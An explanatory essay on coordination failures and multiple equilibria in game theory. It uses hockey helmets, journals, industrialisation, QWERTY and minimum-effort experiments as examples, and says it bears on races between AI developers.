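# Coordination failures with several stable outcomes, and what they imply for races between AI developers

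## Games, Nash equilibria and stable outcomes that are worse than another

A coordination failure occurs when a group has settled into one stable arrangement although another stable arrangement would be better for everyone in it. This can happen even when the members are sensible and well informed, because nobody can do better by changing alone while the others carry on as before. Economists and philosophers have used the idea to explain social conventions and how social contracts form, and more recently people have argued over whether it fits the race between companies that build AI.

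In a well-known case, most National Hockey League (NHL) players in the 1960s skated without helmets. In 1969, after a stick to the head badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, *Newsweek* reported on why other players still didn't wear them. The economist Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with that report. Some players were vain, some thought a helmet would slow them down, and some feared ridicule. One admitted that going without was foolish, but said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't" and that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he vowed to wear a helmet whatever anyone thought, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see he wasn't wearing one.

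Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a game, each player has a set of possible actions, and every combination of the players' actions gives each player a payoff, a number that ranks the outcome by how much that player wants it. The payoff includes everything the player cares about, so a hockey player's payoff reflects both the risk of a fractured skull and the jeers. A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing alone.

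In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The outcome may still be bad, and several players might all gain by changing together. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In a coordination failure, moving from the present equilibrium to the other one would be a Pareto improvement, but no player can bring it about alone.

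The smallest example has two players, Row and Column, with two actions each. "Cooperate" is the action that helps bring about the better outcome (wearing the helmet), and "defect" is the other action. Neither term implies a moral judgment. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both players cooperate and get 4 each. If Row alone switched to defecting, Row would get 3. The same is true of Column, so neither gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row gets 0 and would get 2 by defecting, while Column gets 3 and would get 4 by cooperating. Each would gain by switching alone, so this outcome is not an equilibrium, and neither is the one with the roles reversed. If both defect, each gets 2, and a player who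 alone switched to cooperating would get 0, so mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

The game therefore has two stable equilibria: mutual cooperation, worth 4 to each player, and mutual defection, worth 2. Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more. (In a third equilibrium, each player randomises and cooperates with probability two-thirds, but a small shift in those odds sends both players towards one of the other two.) The players can still end up with 2, because if each expects the other to defect, both defect and both expectations are confirmed. A cautious player also has reason to defect, since mutual defection is risk-dominant here, meaning that defecting has the higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

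Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, written in 1754. Rousseau supposed that early hunters knew they each had to stay at their post to catch a deer, but that a man who saw a hare within reach would go after it "without scruple". Rousseau gave no payoffs, but *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other hunter does, 4 for hunting stag together, and 0 for hunting stag alone. In the matrix above, a defector gets 3 against a cooperator but only 2 against another defector, as if two hare hunters got in each other's way. Skyrms also calls this version a stag hunt, because the players still have to weigh mutual benefit against personal risk.

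### One payoff turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma

Raise the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 5 and leave everything else as it was.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation still gives each player 4, and mutual defection gives each 2. But against a cooperator, Row now gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. A lone cooperator still gains by switching, getting 2 instead of 0, and neither of two defectors gains by switching alone. Defecting is now better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium once a lone defector's payoff exceeds 4, the payoff of mutual cooperation. It is an equilibrium if the lone defector gets 3.9,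 but not 4.1.

The two games differ in their payoffs when one player acts differently from the rest, a situation that may never have occurred. This difference is easy to overlook because people who complain of a bad arrangement usually compare everyone cooperating with everyone defecting, and those payoffs are the same in both games.

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, illustrates the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma with two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. Each wants to row if the other does and to rest if the other rests, so the game is a stag hunt. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, are very tired, and have no hot dinner waiting on the far shore. Both would rather be across the lake than camp for the night,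 but each prefers not to row whatever the other does.

The hockey case can also be read as either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a university teaching module, uses the same *Newsweek* report but models the case as a prisoner's dilemma. It assumes that players without helmets see and hear a little better, overheat less and intimidate their opponents, and that players value the better odds of winning above the extra safety. Under these assumptions, a team whose opponents wear helmets gains by taking its own off, so helmet use cannot last without a rule. Some players did believe that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, but the man who went without one because the others did sounds more like someone in a stag hunt.

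The relative size of four payoffs determines which game of this kind the players face. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

| Game | Ordering | Example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | R 4, T 3, P 2, S 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
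| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | T 5, R 4, P 2, S 0 | Both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | T 5, R 4, S 2, P 0 | One cooperates and the other defects |

Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves, which counts as cooperating, loses face. Each driver does best by holding course if the other will swerve and swerving if the other won't. That gives two equilibria, in each of which the driver who holds course gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 2. Neither equilibrium is better for both players, so they compete over who gives way, and switching from one equilibrium to the other would only change which player loses.

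Two comparisons distinguish these games, provided that R exceeds P. If T is greater than R, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If P is greater than S, a player does best to defect against a defector, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. Only the second inequality holds in a stag hunt, only the first holds in chicken, and both hold in a prisoner's dilemma. When neither holds, cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, and Skyrms calls this case the Prisoner's Delight.

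### Why an agreement holds in one game and not in the other

Schelling made a practical distinction between two kinds of improvement. Some are self-enforcing once people have reached them or confidently expect them, while others need coercion, an enforceable contract or a way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's.

In the stag hunt, players who trust each other's promise to cooperate have reason to keep their own, even without a penalty for breaking it. If Row believes that Column will cooperate, Row's best response is to cooperate too, which yields 4 instead of 3, and the same holds for Column. But talk alone may not make the promise credible. A player who means to defect also gains from a partner who cooperates, getting 3 instead of 2, and would therefore make the same promise.

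In the prisoner's dilemma, Row gains 1 by defecting even when certain that Column will cooperate, so confidence in the other player cannot sustain an agreement to cooperate. The agreement needs outside support, such as an inspector who catches every defection and fines the defector 1.5. A lone defector then keeps 3.5, less than the 4 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because two defectors keep 0.5 each and a player who switched to cooperation alone would get 0. The fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Only a fine above 2 would make cooperation the better action regardless of what the other player does.

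Repeated dealings can discourage defection, as a fine can. In his 2001 address Skyrms supposes that after each round of a prisoner's dilemma there is a 0.6 probability of another. He compares two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so with the payoffs used here, two conditional cooperators each expect 10 in total. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator expects 8, made up of 5 in the first round and 2 in each later one. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector expects 3. These totals are ordered as in a stag hunt, and they stay in that order whenever the probability of another round is above one in three.

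According to Skyrms, the prospect of future rounds turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. This does not solve the problem of cooperation, because each player still needs some trust that the other is not a constant defector. The change also fails to occur if a single defection can end the contest, since the other side then has no later round in which to retaliate.

The same definitions apply to larger groups, where nobody wants to switch first without confidence that enough others will follow. Schelling also found that the size of the group can decide which game it is in. Suppose that cooperating becomes the better choice for an individual only once a fixed number of others do it. A large population then has two equilibria, one where everybody cooperates and one where nobody does. A smaller population may not have enough people to reach that number, in which case it faces a prisoner's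 dilemma.

### Which game a real group is in

The later history of helmets in hockey offers some evidence for the stag hunt over the prisoner's dilemma. Barry (2019), in *Helmet holdouts*, reports that only about 30 percent of NHL players still went bareheaded in the 1978–79 season, so most had started wearing helmets before the league required them. From June 1979 the league required helmets for new players and let veterans sign a waiver. It then dropped the requirement for two seasons, starting in 1992. Barry names one player who went bareheaded in ordinary league games during that time, Greg Smyth of the Calgary Flames, who remembered trying it for ten games before he put his helmet back on. If playing bareheaded gave an edge worth the danger, as the prisoner's dilemma reading requires, more players should have tried it. This evidence applies only to the players of 1992, however. Many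 of them had probably worn helmets since they were boys, and their payoffs may have differed from those of the men *Newsweek* described in 1969.

Not every player wanted the change. Guy Lafleur took his helmet off in his fourth season and thought he played better without it, and Ron Duguay disliked having anything on his head. Such players were worse off in a league where everyone wore helmets, so the switch was not strictly a Pareto improvement, no matter how many others welcomed it. In real cases, unlike in the matrix, a switch usually leaves someone worse off.

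Social media is a more recent case. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students made choices about their accounts with real money at stake. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. Yet the average user would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for all participating students on campus, including themselves, and $6 to have the same done with Instagram. Users were again divided, with 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users putting a negative value on the platform's existence.

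These students look trapped, but not necessarily in a stag hunt. When the experimenters told users that all the other participants at their university would also be asked to leave, so that some presumably would, the average payment users required to leave fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. A student's reason to stay therefore weakens as others leave. In a stag hunt, that reason would disappear once everyone else had left, and the last user would prefer to leave too. Otherwise, students would drift back to the apps after leaving together, and an agreement to quit would need enforcing. Bursztyn and colleagues did not measure the payment a user would require to leave an otherwise empty platform, which would settle whether this is a stag hunt.

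## Why repairing one part of a system often fails

A student's reason to stay on TikTok weakens as other students leave, and a hockey player has less to fear from wearing a helmet when his teammates wear theirs. In both cases, a person's incentive to take an action grows as more people take it, which economists call strategic complementarity. When this effect is strong enough, a group can have several equilibria. A reform that reaches only part of such a group, or changes only one of several practices that depend on each other, can fail even though the complete change would have lasted.

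Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, distinguished complementarity from spillovers. A spillover occurs when one person's action raises or lowers somebody else's payoff. Complementarity also requires the action to strengthen the other person's reason to do the same. Measles vaccination has spillovers without complementarity. People are safer when their neighbours get the vaccine, but they then have less to gain from getting it themselves.

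Complementarity does not guarantee a second equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, a player who cooperates rather than defecting loses 2 if the other defects and 1 if the other cooperates. The other player's cooperation reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the other player's cooperation turns a loss of 2 into a gain of 1, so mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

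Cooper and John proved a similar condition for actions that come in degrees, such as hours of work. A group of similar people can have several equilibria only if, at some point, a person's best response rises by at least one hour for each extra hour that all the others work. Suppose instead that each member of a team wants to work 10 hours a week plus half the hours that each of the others works. The team settles at 20 hours each. If a bonus adds one hour to the time each person wants to work, the team settles at 22, because each person's extra work leads the others to work more. When the bonus ends, the team drifts back to 20, its only equilibrium without the bonus.

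A model by the economist John Bryant, which Cooper and John also discuss, has many equilibria. Each person's output depends on their own effort or everyone else's, whichever is lower. Nobody gains by working harder than the rest, and up to a ceiling, nobody gains by working less. Any common level of effort below the ceiling is therefore an equilibrium, and a team can stay at a low one indefinitely.

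### One hundred scholars and a new journal

Suppose that 100 scholars all publish in an expensive old journal. A paper there is worth 59 to its author, whatever the others do. A paper in a new, free journal is worth 1 to its author for every other scholar who uses that journal, because they will read and cite it. A scholar therefore gains by moving only if at least 60 others use the new journal. If nobody has moved, a scholar who moves alone gets 0 instead of 59. If everybody has moved, each gets 99, and a scholar who went back alone would get 59. Everyone staying and everyone moving are therefore both equilibria, and all 100 scholars prefer the second.

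A foundation now pays 20 scholars to move for a year. Each has 19 fellow users, so a paper in the new journal is worth 19 to them, which is 40 less than before. The foundation has to make up the difference, which costs 800 in total. The other 80 scholars would get only 20 by joining, so they stay where they are. When the payments stop, the 20 go back. Every scholar would prefer that everyone used the new journal, but an onlooker could easily conclude that they dislike it.

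Suppose the foundation persuades 65 scholars to move at the same time. Each has 64 fellow users and gets 64, which is 5 more than the old journal offered, so the foundation has no losses to cover. The remaining 35 would get at least 65 by joining. They move one after another until all 100 use the new journal, and nobody has a reason to return.

The critical mass, meaning the share of a group that must change before the rest gain by following, is 60 percent here. A reform that converts 55 scholars therefore has no more lasting effect than one that converts 20. Converting 55 does cause a smaller total loss, 275 a year, because each scholar loses only 5. The hard part of the large reform is getting so many people to move at once when each would lose by moving early.

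### Repairs that do harm alone and good together

The scholars in this example all make the same choice, but in most institutions the people who would have to change have different jobs and want different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined such cases in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) to explain how a society full of capable people can leave a serious and fixable problem alone for years. He sorted the causes into three groups, "somewhat arbitrarily" by his own description.

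In some cases, the people who make a decision don't benefit from it. A scientist who repeats someone else's small study on a larger scale helps patients, but the credit goes to the original discoverer. In other cases, the decision-maker cannot get reliable information from the people who have it. The seller of a sound used car cannot prove it is sound, because the seller of a bad one would say the same things. Buyers therefore offer less, and honest sellers leave the market. Yudkowsky's third category is coordination failure, in which a system is broken in several places at once, so no single actor can fix it.

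Academic publishing is one of Yudkowsky's main examples. Hiring committees favour candidates with papers in prestigious journals because the strongest candidates publish there, and researchers send their best papers to those journals because committees look there. An editor who demanded something unusual, such as independent replication of every result, would lose the best papers to other journals. Funders, in his simplified picture, want their names linked with famous scientists. Publishers can then charge high prices for journals that unpaid academics review and edit. Everyone except perhaps the publisher might prefer another system, but each responds sensibly to what the others do.

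A simple numerical example shows why it is so hard to reform such a system one piece at a time. Suppose that authors choose between the old journals and new ones, and that hiring committees either rely on the old journals' names or judge the papers themselves, wherever they appear. The authors' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Committees go by the old journals | Committees judge papers wherever they appear |
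|---|---|---|
| Authors stay with the old journals | 5, 5 | 4, 3 |
| Authors move to the new journals | 1, 3 | 7, 7 |

The total payoff starts at 10. If only the committees change, they spend time reading papers that the old journals have already sorted, and the total falls to 7. If only the authors change, their careers suffer, the committees overlook good candidates, and the total falls to 4. If both change, the total rises to 14. An evaluator who tried each repair separately would find losses of 3 and 6 and would probably reject both, even though together they produce a gain of 4.

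With only two parties, the problem can be solved if the committees change first and can bear their loss for long enough, because authors then get 7 by following instead of 4. But in practice "the committees" are hundreds of separate universities, and authors will not change their habits for one of them. A third party makes the problem even harder. Suppose that funders also go by the old journals, and that each of the three groups gains from changing only once the other two have changed. If one group then changes alone, neither of the others will follow, however long it persists. Two groups would have to change together before the third gained by joining them.

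Yudkowsky makes a similar point about research that would do a great deal of good but bring the scientist few citations and the funder little prestige. A public-spirited scientist can't find a funder for it, and a public-spirited funder can't find a qualified scientist to do it. If only one of the two groups lacked an incentive, a single idealist in that group could get the research done.

He supports this account with examples and invented dialogues, but does not measure how much committees rely on journal names or how much a university would lose by ignoring them. His account explains well how a system could get stuck, but it is weaker evidence that academic publishing is stuck this way.

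### Factories that pay only if others are built

Economists who study poor countries have worked on the same problem since at least 1943, when Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that many industries could profitably modernise together even if none could break even alone, because each would create customers for the others. In *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny modelled this "big push" to find out when the argument holds.

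The model closest to Rosenstein-Rodan's idea has many trades, and people spend the same amount on each trade's goods. In every trade, cottage workers make one unit of goods per unit of labour and sell it at a price of 1. One firm in each trade could build a factory, which takes a fixed amount of labour to set up but then lets each worker make more than a cottage worker does. People dislike factory work, so the firm must pay them extra. It cannot charge more than 1, because its customers would buy from cottage workers instead.

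Suppose there are 100 workers for each trade, the cottage wage is 1 and the factory wage is 1.5. Setting up a factory takes 20 workers, so it costs 30. Each further worker makes 2 units, so a unit costs 0.75 in wages and, at a price of 1, leaves a margin of 0.25. While everyone else works in cottages, people have 100 to spend on each trade's goods. A lone factory therefore sells 100 units and earns 25 over its running costs, but setting it up cost 30, so it loses 5.

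If every trade builds a factory, each factory has 80 workers left for production, who make 160 units. Wages for all 100 of its workers come to 150, so it makes a profit of 10. The technology and prices are the same as before, but customers have more to spend because the factories pay them more. The model's equations also give the results when only some trades build factories.

| Share of trades with a factory | Spending on each trade's goods | Profit of each factory |
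|---|---|---|
| A single factory | 100 | −5 |
| 20% | 107 | −3.3 |
| 50% | 120 | 0 |
| 65% | 129 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 160 | 10 |

If a government built factories in a fifth of the trades, every one would lose money, and the government might decide that the country was not ready for industry. With factories in 65 percent of trades, each would make a profit and the remaining trades would gain by building their own. Murphy and colleagues therefore suggest that investment subsidies can work if the government spreads them widely enough to reach a critical mass.

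They also showed that the second equilibrium disappears if factories pay the same wage as cottages, because a factory then adds to other firms' sales only through the profits its owners spend. A factory that loses money makes the country poorer and reduces other firms' sales. For example, if setting up a factory takes 60 workers, a lone factory loses 10, and each would lose 20 if every trade had one. The firms still depend on each other, but a big push would only increase their losses. If factories pay higher wages than cottages, a factory can lose money and still help other firms, because its workers spend their extra pay.

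The wage model also depends on factories selling mainly at home, because a factory that can export freely does not need its neighbours' workers as customers. Murphy and colleagues defend this assumption with figures from fast-growing economies between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. In those with more than 20 million people, domestic demand accounted for 72 to 74 percent of the growth in industrial output. Even in South Korea, a famous exporter, it accounted for 53 percent between 1955 and 1973. These figures show that home markets mattered a great deal, but a country with only one equilibrium could have similar figures. Murphy and colleagues also advise caution about basing policy on such simple models.

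Economists still use the idea. In *Coordinating business cycles*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) model booms and recessions in an economy where firms want to produce more when other firms do, which again gives several equilibria.

### Would people keep to the new practice?

People often call any widely disliked arrangement a coordination failure. Yudkowsky uses "coordination problem" broadly enough to include the prisoner's dilemma, although he says the frustrating cases are those in which a better stable state exists. The two kinds of problem need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that everyone has already changed and ask whether each actor would keep to the new practice. If so, the group needs help only with making the change, but if some would gain by going back, it also needs lasting enforcement.

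The new journal passes this test because a scholar who returned to the old one alone would drop from 99 to 59. Whole editorial boards have sometimes resigned together to start a new journal, which makes sense if they expected their authors to follow and stay.

Stricter standards for the same journals might not sustain themselves. If every journal refused to print a result until an independent team had repeated it, a journal that dropped the rule could print exciting results sooner, and authors in a hurry would prefer it. If hiring committees did not mind, that journal would gain and its rivals would have to drop the rule too, so the editors would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But if committees distrusted results that nobody had repeated, a journal would lose by dropping the rule, and the rule would need no enforcement. The same academic system can therefore contain one reform that sustains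 itself and another that does not.

The owner of an expensive journal would not want the change. Scholars can have both a coordination failure among themselves and a conflict of interest with their publisher, and a plan that addresses only the first will meet resistance from the publisher. Yudkowsky's example of occupational licensing is also mainly a conflict of interest. He imagines carpenters who persuade legislators to require a long apprenticeship for anyone who makes chairs. The carpenters gain from keeping factories out and their customers pay more, so no switch would please both.

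The test also identifies problems that one group can fix alone. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued safety standards, and anaesthetists had good reason to follow them because patients often sued when something went wrong. Yudkowsky reports that deaths from anaesthesia fell a hundredfold after anaesthetists began to track outcomes and adopted simple monitoring standards. An anaesthetist who watches a patient's oxygen more closely saves lives even if surgeons, insurers and medical schools change nothing.

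The test is hard to apply because it concerns a situation that may never have existed. For companies racing to build AI, the question is whether one of them would stay slow once all its rivals had slowed down. We can guess from the actors' incentives, but better evidence comes from places that have already changed, or from periods when enforcement lapsed, such as after the NHL stopped requiring helmets in 1992.

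Passing the test does not prove that the new arrangement is better. Murphy and colleagues note that in one variant of their model the equilibrium with more investment might be less efficient, because the conditions that create two equilibria are separate from those that make one preferable. Diagnosing a coordination failure therefore also requires evidence that people would be better off after the switch, which was the main point of dispute in the best-known example.

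### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why English-language keyboards still begin with QWERTY. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington, which took over manufacture in 1873, made the last adjustments. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs avoided the jams in other ways, and some put ten common letters, enough to spell over 70 percent of English words, in one row. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

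David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first adapted to Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and new typists wanted to learn the keyboard that employers owned, so each choice of QWERTY made the next more likely. Rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

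David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came mainly from the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey designed in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He also mentioned that Dvorak typists held most of the world's typing speed records and quoted an Apple advertisement that promised typing 20 to 40 percent faster.

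*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. August Dvorak, the Navy's chief expert in time-and-motion studies, had directed its wartime study. A later study by the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, found little advantage in his keyboard and ended serious efforts to switch. If the two keyboards are about equally good, QWERTY could have won for the reasons David gave without leaving anyone worse off. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) distinguishes the claim that the past influences the future, which hardly anyone disputes, from the stronger claim that it locks people into choices that no longer suit them.

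*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a page of research notes and recommended reading, accuses the sceptics of "an unnatural affection for market allocation" and points out that switching costs can hold an inferior technology in place. They can, but they also affect what counts as a failure. If typists would lose more by retraining than they would ever gain, even if everybody switched together, they are better off staying with QWERTY. In that case they are not in a coordination failure today, though they might regret what happened in the 1890s.

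Sceptics also cite a laboratory experiment that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published in 2009. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, and concluded that the danger of doing so lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because a laboratory session cannot easily reproduce years of practice on one keyboard. But scholars have not returned to David's view either. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, write that his article left many people with two important misconceptions.

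David mentioned a detail that counts against his explanation for why people still use QWERTY today. The Apple IIc computer, which was new when he wrote, had a switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to something very close to Dvorak, and people can now make the same change in an ordinary computer's settings. A typist who would gain from Dvorak no longer has to wait for employers, manufacturers or other typists. If few people make the change anyway, then either the gain is small or relearning is too much trouble, and getting everyone to change together would not alter either of those.

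Yudkowsky warned that careless people will find a broken system every time they look for one, "whether or not it's there". He recommended testing a diagnosis by asking what else would be true if it were correct. His example was American babies who suffered liver damage because all the fat in their intravenous food came from soybean oil. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch a safer formula from a hospital in Boston, which they would hardly have done if, as a cynic might say, the parents did not care enough to demand something better.

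## What decides which equilibrium a group settles in

In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how rational players would choose between equilibria. It uses both payoff dominance and risk dominance, which can select different equilibria. In the stag hunt with the payoffs used so far, payoff dominance selects mutual cooperation, while risk dominance selects mutual defection.

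Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance first priority, as Crawford (1991) notes in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. Their choice is easy to defend, because if one equilibrium is best for everyone and everyone can see that, each player has some reason to expect the others to aim for it. But the argument depends entirely on that expectation, and a player who doubts it has to weigh the gain from cooperating with the others against the loss from cooperating alone.

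### How confident a cooperator has to be

Let p be the probability, in Row's estimation, that Column will cooperate. With the letters introduced earlier for the four payoffs, Row gets pR + (1 − p)S on average by cooperating and pT + (1 − p)P by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what Row gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and P − S is what Row loses by cooperating with a defector. The two sides are equal when p has the value

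p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the running matrix, cooperating yields 1 more than defecting if the other player cooperates and 2 less if the other player defects, so p* is 2/3. A player who thinks the other is 60 percent likely to cooperate should defect, because the expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. In a symmetric game like this one, mutual cooperation is risk-dominant if p* is below one-half, and mutual defection is if p* is above it.

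Suppose the lone defector's payoff drops from 3 to 1 and the other payoffs stay the same. Cooperating with a cooperator now pays 3 more than defecting against one, and p* falls to 2/5. Against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating still pays 2 on average, but defecting pays 1.5 instead of 2.5. Mutual cooperation is now risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Raising the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1.5 in the original matrix also makes mutual cooperation risk-dominant, because p* falls to 1/3.

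Neither change affects the payoffs in the two equilibria, which are still 4 and 2. The payoff from mutual cooperation, R, also matters, because a larger R lowers p*, but a group can have much to gain from mutual cooperation and still find it too risky.

### Groups in which everyone must cooperate

In a larger group, one defector may be enough to make cooperation fail. Suppose a cooperator gets 4 if everyone else cooperates and 0 otherwise, while a defector gets 3 if everyone else cooperates and 2 otherwise. Cooperating is still worthwhile only for a player who is at least two-thirds sure of success, but success now requires all the others to cooperate.

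If each of the other n − 1 players cooperates independently with probability q, the probability that they all cooperate is q^(n − 1). This must be at least 2/3, so with six players, each of the other five must be about 92 percent likely to cooperate. With two players, 67 percent is enough.

| Players | Needed from each of the others if p* is 2/3 | Needed from each of the others if p* is 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
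| 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 3 | 82% | 63% |
| 6 | 92% | 83% |
| 15 | 97% | 94% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 99.1% |

Better payoffs make cooperation much more likely in a pair but hardly more likely in a group of a hundred, where each member has to be almost certain that every other member will cooperate.

These figures assume that the others decide independently. If they all respond to the same event, so that either all of them cooperate or none does, a 67 percent chance of cooperation is enough for a group of any size. The figures also assume that everyone must cooperate. If a cooperator among six players needs only four of the other five, each has to be about 77 percent likely to cooperate, rather than 92. The requirement was looser still for the hundred scholars who might move to a new journal, because a scholar who moved needed only 60 of the other 99 to move too.

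### The minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test of the effect of group size. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort. In each round a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. The students could not talk to one another. After each round they learned the group's lowest effort.

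| Own effort | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

This is a version of John Bryant's model, in which any common level of effort is an equilibrium. The students would earn the most if they all chose 7. An extra unit of effort costs 10 cents and earns 20 if everyone else goes at least as high, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above one-half. For a pair, p* is therefore exactly one-half, and neither risk criterion favours high or low effort. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be about 95 percent likely to go as high for the extra unit to be worthwhile.

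Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds. Weber (2006) reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the lowest effort in all seven groups was 1 from the fourth round on. By the tenth round, 72 percent of the students were choosing 1, according to Crawford. When everyone in a group chose 1, each student earned 70 cents a round instead of a possible $1.30.

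The students understood the game. In some sessions the experimenters next made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7. In the first round 84 percent of the students chose it, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the experimenters brought back the cost of effort, 84 percent of the students were choosing 1 within five rounds, although they had just seen nearly everyone in the room choose 7.

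Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. Of the 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached the best equilibrium. But when the experimenters changed the partners every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend, so small group size only partly explains the fixed pairs' success. Only a student who keeps the same partner can choose 7 in one round to encourage that partner to choose 7 in the next. The changing pairs are therefore the cleaner test of a threshold of one-half, and their lack of a clear trend is about what that threshold would lead one to expect.

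Weber combined these results with those of later experiments on variants of the game. The table gives the lowest effort in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Most of the decline happens between two players and six. The larger groups are few, but they all ended in the same place.

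*Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri, 2008) compared several theories with the choices students made in the first round of these and related games, and payoff dominance fitted those choices better than risk dominance did. In the large groups, though, first choices varied widely, and with 15 people somebody was likely to choose a low number. Students who had chosen high numbers then lost money and chose lower ones in later rounds.

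Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran games in which each student's pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close the student's own effort was to it, so no single student could pull the whole group down. The groups, mostly of nine, started from different medians, and with three minor exceptions each settled within ten rounds at its own first-round median. Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria predicts this dependence on the first round.

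All these students played for modest sums, about $6 to $35 for a typical two-hour session, and could not make promises to each other. The experiments show how hard it is to coordinate without communicating, which is harder than the task most companies or governments face.

### What slight private doubts do

A stag hunt has two equilibria if its payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied players who instead see the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that, for two players with two actions each, only one way to play remains as the errors shrink toward zero, and it leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. They called such a game a global game because the players have to consider a range of games they might be in.

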